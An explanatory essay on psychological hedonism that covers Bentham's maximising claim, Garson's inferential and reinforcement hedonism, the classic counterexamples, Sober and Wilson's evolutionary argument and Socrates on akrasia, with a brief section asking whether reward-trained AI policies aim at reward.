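# Psychological hedonism: do agents always do what they expect to be most rewarding?

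## What the claim says and how its versions differ

Psychological hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain, or the prospect of them, ultimately move people to act. It describes human motivation without recommending anything. Ethical hedonism is the view that only pleasure is worth having for its own sake, and a person can accept either view while rejecting the other. Both were most popular in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, strong versions of the psychological view now have very little support.

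"Pleasure" has a broad meaning in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts relief, gratitude, tranquillity and Schadenfreude as pleasures, and boredom, guilt and grief as pains. So a man who gives up his Saturday to help a friend move because he would feel bad if he didn't is not a counterexample, because he is avoiding a pain. An objection that applies only to the pleasures of food, drink and sex doesn't refute psychological hedonism.

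The best-known statement of psychological hedonism comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, written in 1780 and published in 1789. Its first sentence places mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Bentham claims that pain and pleasure show people what they ought to do, and also that they determine what people will do. The first claim is ethical hedonism, and the second is psychological hedonism. He states the second in a very strong form, saying that pleasure and pain govern everything people do, say and think, and that any attempt to escape their control only confirms it.

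The claim that pleasure *determines* action is stronger than the claim that it *motivates* action, because people don't always act on their motives. Someone lying in bed may want only the enjoyment of a morning swim and still not get up. This is consistent with the claim about motivation, since her only motive was pleasure. But if pleasure determines what people do, it must also explain why she stayed in bed (perhaps she expected more pleasure from the warmth of the bed). Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines psychological hedonism by the more modest claim about motivation. An even weaker version holds that pleasure and pain often have some influence on what people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this version as uncontroversially true but not much use to philosophers, and adds that Bentham's commitment to the strong form eventually began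 to wane.

### The maximising claim

In the strongest version, an agent always takes the option it expects to be most rewarding. For humans, reward means the balance of pleasure over pain.

Take an agent choosing among a set of options *A*. For each option *a*, let *p(s | a)* be the probability that the agent itself gives to outcome *s* if it takes *a*, and let *r(s)* be the net pleasure that the agent expects to get from that outcome. The expected reward of the option is then

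*R(a)* = Σ *p(s | a)* × *r(s)*, summed over the outcomes *s*,

and the maximising claim is that the agent always takes an option *a\** for which *R(a\*)* ≥ *R(a)* for every *a* in *A*.

The formula assumes that all pleasures can be measured on one scale. The psychologist Karl Duncker (1941), in *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, credits Immanuel Kant with the keenest modern formulation of the view. Kant compares the pleasure-seeker to a man who wants money to spend and doesn't care whether the gold came from a mountain or from river sand. Such a person asks only how much pleasure an idea will bring, and for how long. Kant meant this to describe natural strivings, not duty. Bentham's method for weighing pleasures has a similar structure to the formula. He lists intensity and duration, which determine the size of *r*, and certainty, which corresponds to *p*. He also lists nearness in time,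 but the formula doesn't specify whether a pleasure next year counts for less than the same pleasure tonight. A defender has to settle that before looking at anyone's choices, because a discount rate picked afterwards can make almost any choice between now and later come out as the best one.

Both *p* and *r* describe what the agent believes, and those beliefs may be wrong. The claim is therefore compatible with people often doing things that turn out to be thoroughly unpleasant, although this is a familiar objection to it. Suppose a man thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that his shower is warm, which would be worth +5 to him, and a 1 per cent chance that it is scalding, which would be worth −50. The shower's expected reward is 4.95 − 0.5 = 4.45, and staying dry is worth 0. He steps in and gets −50. He still took the option that he expected to be best, so his choice is consistent with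 the claim. The same reply applies to what philosophers call the paradox of hedonism, the plausible idea that people who chase pleasure often end up with less of it than they would otherwise have had. These people may still be doing what they expect to be most rewarding, even if their expectations are wrong.

A single genuine "knowing-choice case", in which an agent takes one option while expecting another available option to be more rewarding, would refute the maximising claim, because the claim is about what agents always do. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is an obvious place to look for one. An akratic agent freely does one thing while judging another available option better. This is a knowing-choice case only if the agent means "more pleasant" by "better".

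Hedonists can fall back on a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation is that people are moved by what they think will bring a maximal *or sufficient* balance of pleasure. Someone who stops at the first decent restaurant, though she expects a nicer one round the corner, fits the "sufficient" version. She fits the maximising version only if she expects the displeasure of walking further to outweigh the extra pleasure of the better dinner.

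The maximising claim and the claim about motivation can also be true or false independently, though Bentham did not separate them. Suppose a woman cares about her children for their own sake, and helping them is always the option she expects to enjoy most. Her choices fit the maximising claim, but she isn't aiming at pleasure. So the fact that someone's choices fit the claim doesn't show what they were aiming at. Now suppose a man is motivated only by pleasure, but regularly takes a smaller immediate pleasure when he expects he would enjoy the alternative more. The maximising claim is false of him.

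### Wanting something for its own sake

Philosophers distinguish instrumental desires from ultimate ones to ask what someone is aiming at. In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Justin Garson (2016) defines a desire as *instrumental* if the agent has it only because she believes that satisfying it will promote (cause or be part of) the satisfaction of some other desire. A desire is *ultimate* if it isn't instrumental, so it would survive even if the agent stopped believing that it led to anything else she wanted. A commuter's desire to catch the 8.15 is instrumental because it would vanish if she learned that the office was closed.

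Garson pictures desires as a ladder with the ultimate ones at the top. An agent can have several ultimate desires, and they can conflict. Whether a desire is ultimate can also change over time. A man might take up running purely for his health and, ten years later, want to run even when his doctor says it does him no good.

Psychological hedonism depends on this distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake, because people plainly want things other than pleasure. In the eighteenth century Joseph Butler listed esteem, being loved and knowledge, and David Hume added fame, power, vengeance and the happiness of others. These examples are close to decisive against the crude thesis that every desire has one's own pleasure as its object. Hedonists reply that people want all of these things only as means. On their view, people want fame, or their friends' happiness,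 only because they think it will or might bring them pleasure, and their ultimate aim is always their own pleasure and freedom from pain.

Psychological hedonism is a narrow form of egoism, the view that all ultimate desires concern the agent's own welfare. Unlike hedonism, egoism allows that some people want power or health for its own sake. Both views would be false if anyone had even one ultimate desire for somebody else's good.

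The answer to Butler and Hume makes the debate harder to settle, because it now depends on which desires are ultimate. Nobody can tell that from behaviour, since a person who helps her brother for his sake may do exactly the same things as one who helps him for the good feeling it gives her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that even designing a feasible study to separate the two kinds of desire would be a serious challenge.

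### Pleasure and utility

Economists and decision theorists often say that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and their formula looks just like the one above. But the meaning of "utility" has changed, so the maximising claim is not a commonplace of economics.

For Bentham, utility was the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he thought came to the same thing. In modern decision theory, utility is a numerical representation of a preference ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, then there is a function *u* such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected *u*. One condition is that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The theorem applies regardless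 of why the agent has those preferences. A monk who consistently prefers fasting to feasting has a utility function that gives fasting the higher number, whether he enjoys fasting, hates it or feels nothing.

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. If *u* represents somebody's preferences, so does 3*u* + 7, because it ranks every gamble in the same order. Pleasure and pain, by contrast, seem to have a natural zero, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Moving that point would turn some pains into pleasures.

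An agent who always maximises expected pleasure has a utility function, namely pleasure, but other agents with utility functions may be maximising almost anything. Evidence that people choose consistently is therefore not evidence that they choose what they expect to enjoy. Someone who uses "pleasure" to mean whatever the agent turned out to prefer has replaced hedonism with the weaker claim that agents maximise some utility function, and the result can be criticised as empty.

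### When the pleasure occurs

Versions of hedonism also differ in when the pleasure occurs. The formula discussed so far is a hedonism of the future, in which people act for the pleasure they expect to get. Psychologists of the 1920s and 1930s named versions that place the pleasure at other times. Troland (1928) has a "hedonism of the past" in *The fundamentals of human motivation*, as Duncker notes, and William McDougall wrote of a "hedonism of the present".

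On the present-tense reading, a person is moved by how pleasant something is now. McDougall had in mind how pleasure in an activity keeps the activity going. On a bolder form of this reading, someone weighing two courses of action chooses the one that is more pleasant to think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) names the philosopher Moritz Schlick's *Problems of Ethics* as the classic statement of this form. It can explain cases that are hard to explain on the forward-looking version. A soldier who expects to die has no later pleasure to look forward to, but he may find the thought of saving his comrades more bearable now than the thought of having let them die.

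Duncker doubted that the pleasantness of a desired prospect is a present feeling. A friend told him that the idea of a plateful of strawberries gave him actual pleasure, but said he would rather have the real strawberries than that pleasure. Duncker then imagined taking away the good berries until only poor ones remained, and the friend still preferred the real berries as long as they were at all pleasant. Duncker concluded that no imagined pleasure, however great, equals even the smallest real one, and that the pleasantness of a desired object is therefore not an ordinary felt pleasure. He added the case of an explorer dying of thirst in a desert, for whom the image of water is a torment.

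The explorer example is the better argument against Schlick. The friend was comparing two prospects, eating berries and sitting there imagining them, so a follower of Schlick can say that the thought of eating was the more pleasant of the two. The explorer finds the thought of water dreadful, yet it still moves him. Duncker admitted that even this argument has a gap, since the misery of thirst might be masking some real pleasure in the image.

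On the backward-looking reading, past pleasure formed a habit, and the habit now produces the act without any thought. Duncker compares Troland's version to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", on which pleasure "stamps in" the response that led to it by strengthening connections between nerve cells. An animal needs no idea of the future for this to happen, and the resulting act need not be the best option available. Suppose a man has walked to the same café every morning for years because the coffee was good. The café changes hands and he knows the coffee is now bad, but he still walks there for a week or two. The backward-looking reading predicts this behaviour, which is a problem for the maximising claim unless the walk or the familiar table makes up for the coffee.

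### Pleasure as the aim and pleasure as the cause

Garson thinks this difference in time separates two theories, that Bentham's dictum is ambiguous between them, and that philosophers had not noticed the ambiguity.

*Inferential hedonism*, the traditional view, holds that each person's only ultimate desires are for their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Garson calls it inferential because, on this view, every other desire results from reasoning. For example, an agent wants pleasure, believes that a warm meal will bring it, and so wants the meal. Without that belief, the agent would not want the meal.

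*Reinforcement hedonism* is the theory that ultimate desires last only because they are associated with pleasure. It places no limit on what people ultimately want. A person may want her daughter to flourish purely for her daughter's sake, but the desire would soon fade if it were not associated with pleasure. She doesn't have to believe anything about the association. Garson offers a rough analogy with natural selection, in which a person starts with a set of ultimate desires, some inborn and some acquired, and only those associated with pleasure survive.

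The association may arise because satisfying the desire brings pleasure, or because merely imagining its satisfaction does. Garson needs the second possibility to explain desires that last a lifetime without ever being satisfied, such as a monk's desire for sex or anyone's desire for world peace. On his account, each pleasant daydream helps sustain the desire.

It also lets him explain the desire for revenge. A person can badly want revenge and enjoy imagining it while knowing that taking it would probably not be enjoyable. Inferential hedonism can't easily explain this desire, because the person lacks the belief that is supposed to generate it. Reinforcement hedonism can, because the pleasure of the fantasy is enough to sustain the desire.

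The avenger may expect that letting the insult go would feel even worse than revenge she does not enjoy, so the example is not a refutation. Garson also grants that the neuroscience literature contains no well-documented case of a human being who strongly wants something while believing that getting it will bring no pleasure. If the avenger acts while expecting to feel better by letting the matter drop, hers is a knowing-choice case and the maximising claim is false of her. Reinforcement hedonism could still be true, because it does not claim that people pick the most pleasant option.

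Evidence could still overturn reinforcement hedonism. Garson says it would count against the theory if a single brain process turned out to cause both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire, with neither causing the other.

### The same question about trained policies

Garson's distinction also applies to machines that learn from reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a training process scores what a computer system does and uses the scores to change the system. The *policy* is the rule, in practice a trained neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The *reward signal* is the number the training process assigns to a piece of behaviour. A *training update* is the adjustment to the network that follows, meant to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's output. If a language model writes a program, the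 grader might run ten tests on it and return 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

None of this requires the system to feel anything. The reward is a number that the training process uses to alter the network, and the network does not have to receive that number as an input. The question about policies therefore splits in two, as it does for people. The first question, which corresponds to the maximising claim, is whether a trained policy always does what would earn the most reward. The second is whether it aims at reward, meaning that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Alternatively, reward may only have shaped a policy that now aims at something else, or that has nothing that should be called an aim.

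## Arguments for the claim, and choices made against one's own pleasure

Psychological hedonism is a claim about how human motivation works, so it should be judged by evidence. Its supporters have mostly argued for it by reflection rather than empirical research, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) complained in *Psychological Egoism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Psychological Egoism*, Bentham did little more than assume it.

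### From selfishness to pleasure

One argument reaches hedonism by way of egoism:

1. Each person is always motivated to get as much as possible of what they take to be their own good.
2. Each person takes their own good to be the balance of pleasure over pain.
3. So each person is always motivated to get the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

The second premise has some appeal. Garson thinks hedonism is the most plausible form of egoism, because it is hard to see why anyone would want power or wealth without believing that having them would feel good. But some people say that knowing the truth about their marriage would be good for them even if it made them miserable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the premise ungenerously implies that such people don't know their own minds. (Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies any experience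 one likes, puts pressure on the same premise.)

The first premise is egoism itself, and the usual arguments for it are bad. The most tempting one is that people always act on their own desires, so a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger because she wants to must be pleasing herself. Feinberg replies that it is a tautology that a voluntary act springs from the agent's own motive, and nothing about what the motive aims at can follow from a tautology. Whether an act is selfish depends on its aim, and the donor's own desire may be for the stranger to live.

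Another argument holds that if people care about others only because such caring helped their ancestors' genes to spread, the caring must be selfish underneath. John Tilley (2012), in *Hedonism*, answers that the object of a desire differs from what keeps the desire in existence. People may feel thirst only because thirst helped their ancestors to reproduce, but a thirsty man wants water and isn't thinking about descendants. Garson's distinction between pleasure as the aim and pleasure as the cause is similar.

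Egoists also point out that adults use rewards and punishments to teach children to be kind. This is sometimes true, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Warneken and Tomasello (2007) in which children as young as 14 months spontaneously helped a person they believed to be in need. It seems unlikely that infants had already learned that helping brings rewards. The finding damages the argument from teaching, but it doesn't prove altruism, because an egoist can answer that children are born with that belief. And even a child who first shared her toys to get a biscuit may later want to share them without getting one.

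Tilley points out that malice would refute egoism just as well as kindness would. A man who ruins himself to ruin his neighbour, and wants the neighbour's ruin for its own sake, isn't pursuing his own good. So rejecting egoism doesn't require a naive view of human kindness, although some people accept egoism simply because they think it does. Feinberg suspects that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others as often as to save them, and he reports Butler's regret that people aren't more selfish.

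The argument from self-deception is better than these. People often tell themselves they are acting from duty when they really want admiration. Feinberg grants that it is no fallacy to suspect they always do this, but going from "often" to "always" requires a great deal of evidence, which he thought nobody had.

### One explanation for everything

A second argument for hedonism is based on unity. People are sometimes moved by pleasure, and one can explain everything else they do hedonistically too. A single explanation is better than several, so hedonism is the best theory of motivation.

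Hedonistic explanations are easy to find, but explanations based on other motives work just as well. A hedonist can say that a man returns a lost wallet to avoid guilt, works hard to enjoy his boss's favour, and says thank you for dinner to escape disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions survival, self-improvement, care for one's family and living with integrity as alternatives. On the integrity theory, the man returns the wallet because he won't be a thief, works hard because he said he would, and says thank you because he owes it. These theories are all equally unified, and at most one of them can be true.

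Simplicity can be a reason to prefer one theory over another when both explain the evidence equally well, but someone must first show that they do. Hume blamed the love of simplicity for much false reasoning in philosophy. Hedonism may not be the simpler theory, since a person whose only ultimate desire is for pleasure needs many beliefs about how everything else he pursues will lead to it.

There is also some reason to expect desires to have many kinds of object. People think about, fear, admire and hope for a wide range of things, and it would be odd if desire alone were limited to one kind. Nietzsche denied that people in general strive for pleasure.

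### The pleasure of getting what one wants

Success often feels good, and this has persuaded many people that the good feeling was what they wanted all along. The argument is:

1. Whenever people get what they want, they feel pleasure.
2. So pleasure is what they ultimately want.

The premise that satisfying a desire always satisfies the person who has it is false. Tilley gives the example of a man who wants to die by electrocution. If he does, his desire is satisfied, but he feels no satisfaction. In less extreme cases, people get what they wanted and feel little or are disappointed. Satisfying a desire means bringing about the thing desired, while satisfying a person means pleasing him, and the argument looks good only because "satisfy" is used for both.

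Even if every action brought pleasure, it wouldn't follow that people act to get it. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal on every crossing, though nobody sails it across the Atlantic in order to burn coal. Tilley gives the example of a man whose mother lectures him about church and brushing his teeth whenever he visits, though he doesn't visit for the lecture.

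Feinberg goes further and argues that the pleasure can be evidence *against* hedonism. He recounts a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which Abraham Lincoln tells a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish. They pass a sow whose piglets are drowning in a slough. Lincoln stops the coach, wades in and puts the piglets on the bank. When his companion asks how this was selfish, Lincoln replies that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg argues that Lincoln could have driven on in comfort if he had cared nothing for the pigs, so his relief depended on a concern for them that he already had.

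### Butler's stone and the hedonist's repair

Butler gave the general form of this argument in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He held that mankind has "various instincts and principles of action", some leading most directly to private good and others to the good of the community. He argued that the appetites aim at external things, and that pleasure comes from the fit between the appetite and the thing. Without an appetite for food, he wrote, there would be no more delight in eating it than in "swallowing a stone". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a runner who comes second. She is delighted if she wanted a place in the top three and miserable if she wanted only to win. The result is the same in both cases, so her pleasure must depend on what she wanted beforehand.

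Hume agreed that people enjoy fame or revenge because they already wanted it. He also argued that kindness, friendship and gratitude appear to be real and disinterested, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks they are disguised self-interest to explain how the disguise works. He thought all attempts had failed. This argument has some force, but not much, because people are poor judges of their own motives, and a hedonist can look inward and report finding only hedonistic ones.

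Butler's argument doesn't cover every pleasure. Sugar on the tongue and an unexpected smell of baking are pleasant even to someone who wasn't wanting anything. But hedonism is a claim about all desires, so Butler needs only some cases like the runner's to refute it.

His real difficulty is that the argument shows the runner had a desire for second place, without showing that the desire was *ultimate*. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson make this objection in *Unto Others* (1998). Butler's account of a meal is

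desire for food → eating → pleasure,

and the hedonist adds a step at the front:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure.

This repair is the reply hedonists also make about esteem and fame. On this view, the desire for food is real, and the pleasure may well depend on it, but the desire is only instrumental, or "non-basic".

The repair also works for Lincoln's case. A man bothered by his neighbour's car alarm has no ultimate desire about the car, but he will be relieved when the noise stops. Thoughts of drowning piglets may have affected Lincoln in the same way. Feinberg is right that something in Lincoln made the pigs' distress unpleasant to him. He assumes that it must have been concern for the pigs for their own sake, but it might have been a brute fact about Lincoln's nervous system.

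Even after the repair, Butler's argument shows that nobody can establish hedonism by pointing to the pleasure that accompanies a good deed, since the pleasure would be there even if it were only a by-product. It also shows that the repaired account is circular in cases like the runner's. The hedonist says she wants second place because she expects it to please her, but it will please her only because she wants it. If she were after only the pleasure of success, she would do better to want to finish last, which is much easier to achieve. The hedonist has to find some other source for the pleasure, such as other people's admiration or an inborn enjoyment of beating them, because the pleasure of getting what she wants doesn't explain why she wants second place. There may always be such a source.

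### The soldier, the deathbed and the parent

Hedonism might still be true even if the arguments for it fail. To refute it, critics look for people who knowingly act against their own pleasure. The three standard examples are not equally good.

A soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, expecting to die painfully. A hedonist might say that he expects a joyful afterlife, or that he does it for half a second of pleasure at his own heroism. If he would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the second explanation would mean giving up about 2.5 billion half-seconds of life for that one. If pleasures add up by intensity and duration, as Bentham thought, the last half-second would have to be about 2.5 billion times as pleasant as the average half-second he gives up, even if the death were painless.

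A more believable explanation is that he couldn't bear to live with the guilt. If he expects the rest of his life to be worth +20 without guilt, and expects guilt to subtract 100, then living is worth −80 and being dead is worth 0. Dying is the better option by hedonistic standards, provided that the pain of the explosion subtracts less than 80.

These explanations make different predictions. If the hope of an afterlife explains such acts, soldiers who expect no afterlife shouldn't perform them. If guilt explains them, the men who perform them should be those who expect guilt to spoil their lives, and one could ask soldiers about this before a battle. Occasionally the grenade is a dud, and one can ask the man who jumped on it what he expected, though his memory may be unreliable. He may say he didn't think about it. If so, he didn't choose the option he expected to be most rewarding, and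 the maximising claim is false of him unless its defenders restrict it to acts that people think about first.

The dying person is a harder case for hedonists. She fights to stay alive although she knows full well that she has much pain and little or no pleasure left. Suppose she expects the next month to be worth −30. If she believes that death is the end, dying tonight is worth 0, yet she chooses the month worth −30. If she gave up, she would feel neither guilt nor pride, because she would be dead.

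The usual hedonist reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that she hangs on because she really believes there is still pleasure to come. A nurse could roughly test this by asking her each morning how she expects the coming week to feel. If she regularly forecasts a bad week and still asks for treatment, the reply looks weak. The hedonist might say instead that she is afraid of the moment of dying. Then the promise of a painless death in her sleep ought to change her mind, and if it doesn't, that explanation looks doubtful too. The remaining reply is that giving up would feel unbearable *now*, but this present-tense version of hedonism concedes that she isn't choosing the future she expects to be most pleasant.

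Parents are the most familiar example and in one way the weakest, because a father who gives his son a good start in life for the son's sake may also expect to enjoy it more than any alternative, and then his is not a knowing-choice case. Hume's version is more demanding. He describes a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. Hume asks what interest she could have had in view. A hedonist has an answer, because if the child's death was going to hurt that much, trying to prevent it was a sensible way to avoid pain. (Butler would then ask why it hurt so much.)

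Testing a parent's motives requires separating the child's welfare from the parent's feelings about it. Suppose a dying father has two options. Under the first, his son will be well provided for, but the father will spend his last week believing the boy is destitute. Under the second, the son will be destitute, but the father will die happy, believing his son is rich. A father who picks the first option seems to care about his son and not just about his own peace of mind. The hedonist can reply that picking the second would make him feel guilty. But suppose the father would also take a drug that makes him forget having chosen, so the guilt would last only until he swallowed it. If he still picks the first option, the hedonist has to say that a few seconds of guilt outweigh a week of anguish. The psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments based on a similar idea, with strangers in need instead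 of children.

None of these cases is a proof, because no one has measured what these people expected. But the hedonist's retellings of them aren't evidence either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have to be more plausible than the ordinary explanation in every case, not just imaginative.

### When the claim becomes empty

The hedonist can win all these arguments too easily, by saying that the soldier must have expected dying to be the most rewarding option because otherwise he wouldn't have chosen it.

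This makes the claim impossible to refute. For any choice, we can assign a reward of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to every other option, so that the agent has picked the option with the highest expected reward. If the dying woman asks for treatment on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, we can say that living was more rewarding on Monday and dying was more rewarding on Tuesday. But we can't use rewards assigned this way to predict what she will do on Wednesday.

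Feinberg suspected that egoists "would allow no conceivable behavior to count as evidence against" their theory, in which case it is true only because of how they define "selfish". A hedonist could similarly define "is motivated" as "aims at pleasure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who uses words to mean whatever he chooses. Critics could accept the definition and still ask whether people ever do things on purpose without aiming at pleasure.

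The charge is fair against people who defend hedonism like this, but it doesn't show that hedonism itself is empty or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an ultimate desire that isn't egoistic would clearly falsify egoism, even if such a desire is hard to detect. It adds that any such difficulty also affects believers in altruism, since they think people have some egoistic ultimate desires too. The maximising claim would be falsified by a case in which someone knowingly chooses the option they expect to be less rewarding.

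So the remedy is to find out what the agent expects before looking at what she does. An experimenter might ask her to rate how pleasant she thinks each option will be, then see whether she takes the one she rated highest. If she doesn't, the defender can say that her ratings were wrong, but he needs a reason other than her choice. Garson concedes that his own reinforcement hedonism faces a similar danger if its supporters use "pleasure" as a name for whatever strengthens desires. He looks to neuroscience to give the word an independent meaning.

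### Would evolution have produced hedonists?

Sober and Wilson tried to avoid the problem of detecting ultimate desires by asking which kind natural selection would have favoured in parents. Human children need help for years, so parents must have evolved some motive to provide it. They might have evolved to want their children's welfare for its own sake, to be hedonists who feel bad when their children do badly, or to have both kinds of motive.

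Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that either the hedonistic or the altruistic design was less available to our ancestors, or that either takes more energy to run. Wanting one's child to eat presumably takes no more energy than wanting to feel good. But they think the altruistic design is more reliable, since hedonistic parents would sometimes stop caring for their children when altruistic parents would carry on.

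Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, describes how a hedonistic parent would have to be motivated to help a child. When the parent notices that the child needs help, he feels bad. He wants to stop feeling bad and believes that helping will do it, so he wants to help. If he stops believing this, he no longer wants to help. A father whose baby cries for hours whatever he does may well conclude after a month that getting up at night doesn't make him feel any better, and that earplugs do. An altruistic father with the same evidence still wants to help the baby.

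Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that children need care for 15 years, and that each year a hedonistic parent has a 2 per cent chance of losing the belief that helping will make him feel better. The chance that he keeps the belief for all 15 years is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 per cent, so about 26 in 100 hedonistic parents stop caring for their children during that time. Altruistic parents don't depend on the belief, so none of them stops for this reason. If a neglected child usually dies, the hedonists are at a large disadvantage.

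Sober and Wilson have other arguments, but Stich shows they are weaker. They say that a parent who sees a child in trouble might not always feel distress, and that evolution would have had to set the amount of distress carefully. Stich replies that fear has both problems and evolved anyway. A tiger on the path has to frighten a person much more than the risk of stubbing a toe while running away, and it does. Sober and Wilson also say that two motives are safer than one. If each motive independently produces help 90 per cent of the time, at least one of them works 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 per cent of the time. But backups take resources, and evolution often does without them. Humans, for example, have no second heart to take over if the first is damaged.

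Stich answers the argument about belief by pointing out that some mental states work like beliefs but don't change in response to evidence. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, speakers follow grammatical rules that they can't introspect, and they go on following them even if their opinions about those rules are completely mistaken. Stich calls such states "sub-doxastic", meaning below the level of belief. Evolution might have fixed "if I help my child, I will feel better" in parents' minds in the same way. The father with the crying baby would then go on wanting to help, whatever the evidence, but only as a means to feeling better, so he would still be a hedonist.

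Garson replies that this narrows the gap in reliability without closing it. The hedonistic design still has an extra part, and a mutation could stop that part from developing. Suppose this happens to 1 parent in 1,000, so that hedonists raise 999 children for every 1,000 that altruists raise. If the difference is heritable and nothing else intervenes, altruists would go from 1 per cent of a large population to half of it in about 4,600 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 115,000 years, which isn't long in evolutionary terms.

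The reply is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the two designs are otherwise alike. A design with more parts is less reliable only if the parts are about equally reliable. Both kinds of parent need an ultimate desire that could fail to develop. The hedonist's desire for pleasure also makes him eat and keep warm, so many selection pressures have protected it, and the desire for a child's welfare might fail more often. If it failed in 1 parent in 500, the hedonist's design would be the more reliable one. Nobody knows these rates. Evolution also doesn't always produce the best available design, so Sober and Wilson's argument is at most one piece of evidence among others. Garson, who finds the argument convincing, claims no more for it.

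The argument is mainly about what parents ultimately want, but it also bears on the maximising claim. Altruistic parents do better than hedonistic ones only when a hedonist would have stopped helping because he no longer expected to feel better for it. If evolution did favour altruists for this reason, some parents get up in the night to help their children even though they expect staying in bed to be more pleasant.

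## Weakness of will and whether it refutes the claim

A father who gets up in the night for his child, although he expects to enjoy staying in bed more, thinks he is doing the right thing. But people also do things they think are a mistake at the time, such as taking a third drink or staying on the sofa when they have essays to mark. This weakness of will, or akrasia, seems to provide many cases in which people knowingly choose what they expect to be less rewarding.

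To refute the maximising claim, a critic needs an example of someone who acts against his own forecast of pleasure, but many of the famous examples only show someone acting against his conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) discusses Huckleberry Finn, who judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but doesn't. Betraying Jim would have made Huck miserable, so he probably took the more pleasant option. *Weakness of the will and the appearance of the good* (2008), a set of university lecture notes, uses Augustine as an example of someone drawn to an act because it is bad. Augustine confessed to stealing pears that he didn't want to eat and throwing them to the pigs, but he also wrote that he enjoyed the theft.

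### Socrates on being overcome by pleasure

Plato's dialogue *Protagoras* argues that nobody acts against what they know to be best. Socrates observes that most people think pleasure, fear or love can drag knowledge around like a slave. They say that a man often knows an act is bad but does it anyway because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates sets out to show that this explanation is ridiculous.

Socrates first gets his imaginary opponents, "the Many", to accept ethical hedonism. According to Clark's *The Strength of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras*, the Many call some pleasures bad only because they lead to later pain, such as illness or poverty, and call some pains good only because they lead to later pleasure. So they have no measure of good and bad other than pleasure and pain. Socrates concludes that "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and that he may swap them.

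The Many believe that a man willingly does what he knows to be bad because *pleasure* overcomes him. Socrates replaces "pleasure" with "good", so that the man does what he knows to be bad because *good* overcomes him. Socrates imagines a questioner who laughs at this and asks whether the good in the act deserved to win. It can't have, because then the act wouldn't have been a mistake. And if good and bad differ only in amount, the good could deserve to win only by being larger than the bad. Socrates then returns to the original claim and replaces "bad" with "painful", so that the man does what he knows to be painful on balance because pleasure overcomes him. If an evening's drinking is worth +10 and the hangover −25, he knowingly accepts 25 units of pain in return for 10 units of pleasure.

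Socrates thinks that what the Many call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance of how much pleasure and pain are at stake. Things look bigger when they are close, and he says the same is true of pleasures and pains. Tonight's +10 appears at full size, while tomorrow's −25 might look like −6, so the evening seems to be worth +4 and the man goes out. He needs a science of measurement that would correct for distance.

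If Socrates is right, the drinker is not a counterexample to the maximising claim, because he takes the option he wrongly expects to be best.

Scholars disagree about what is ridiculous in the Many's explanation. Wolfsdorf (2006) surveys the proposals in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*. Gerasimos Santas thinks that the explanation contradicts psychological hedonism, which Socrates is taking for granted. On that reading, the argument assumes the maximising claim and so can't support it. Wolfsdorf himself thinks the explanation contradicts itself. If the good in an act overcomes the bad, there must be more good in it than bad, but if the act is a mistake, there must be less. This works only if "overcomes" means "outweighs". The Many could reply, without contradiction, that the smaller pleasure had more influence on the man than the larger pain did.

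Whether Socrates assumes psychological hedonism depends partly on how we read the Greek verb forms he uses when he describes weighing pleasures against pains. They could mean either that one *must* take the larger pleasure, which would be a claim about psychology, or that one *ought* to, which would be advice. Clark argues that Socrates does not rely on psychological hedonism here, and points out that he would probably be begging the question if he did.

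Swapping "good" for "pleasant" is also open to dispute, because it requires pleasure and good to be identical. Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, says it is unclear whether Socrates or Plato believed this or only borrowed it from the Many. Anyone who thinks that other things are good can refuse the swap. Suppose a woman goes to a party when she thinks she should be visiting her dying aunt. She thinks the visit would be better, though not more pleasant, and we cannot describe her mistake if "good" means "pleasant".

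Even people who think that pleasure is the only good should hesitate, because Socrates makes the swap inside a description of what the man *knows*. Someone can know that the postman is at the door without knowing that the burglar is at the door, even if the postman is the burglar. In the same way, a man might know that drinking is bad without ever thinking of its badness as an amount of pain. Pasnau thinks the argument has considerable force, but only for idealised agents who can see that all value is of one kind, so ordinary people could still be akratic.

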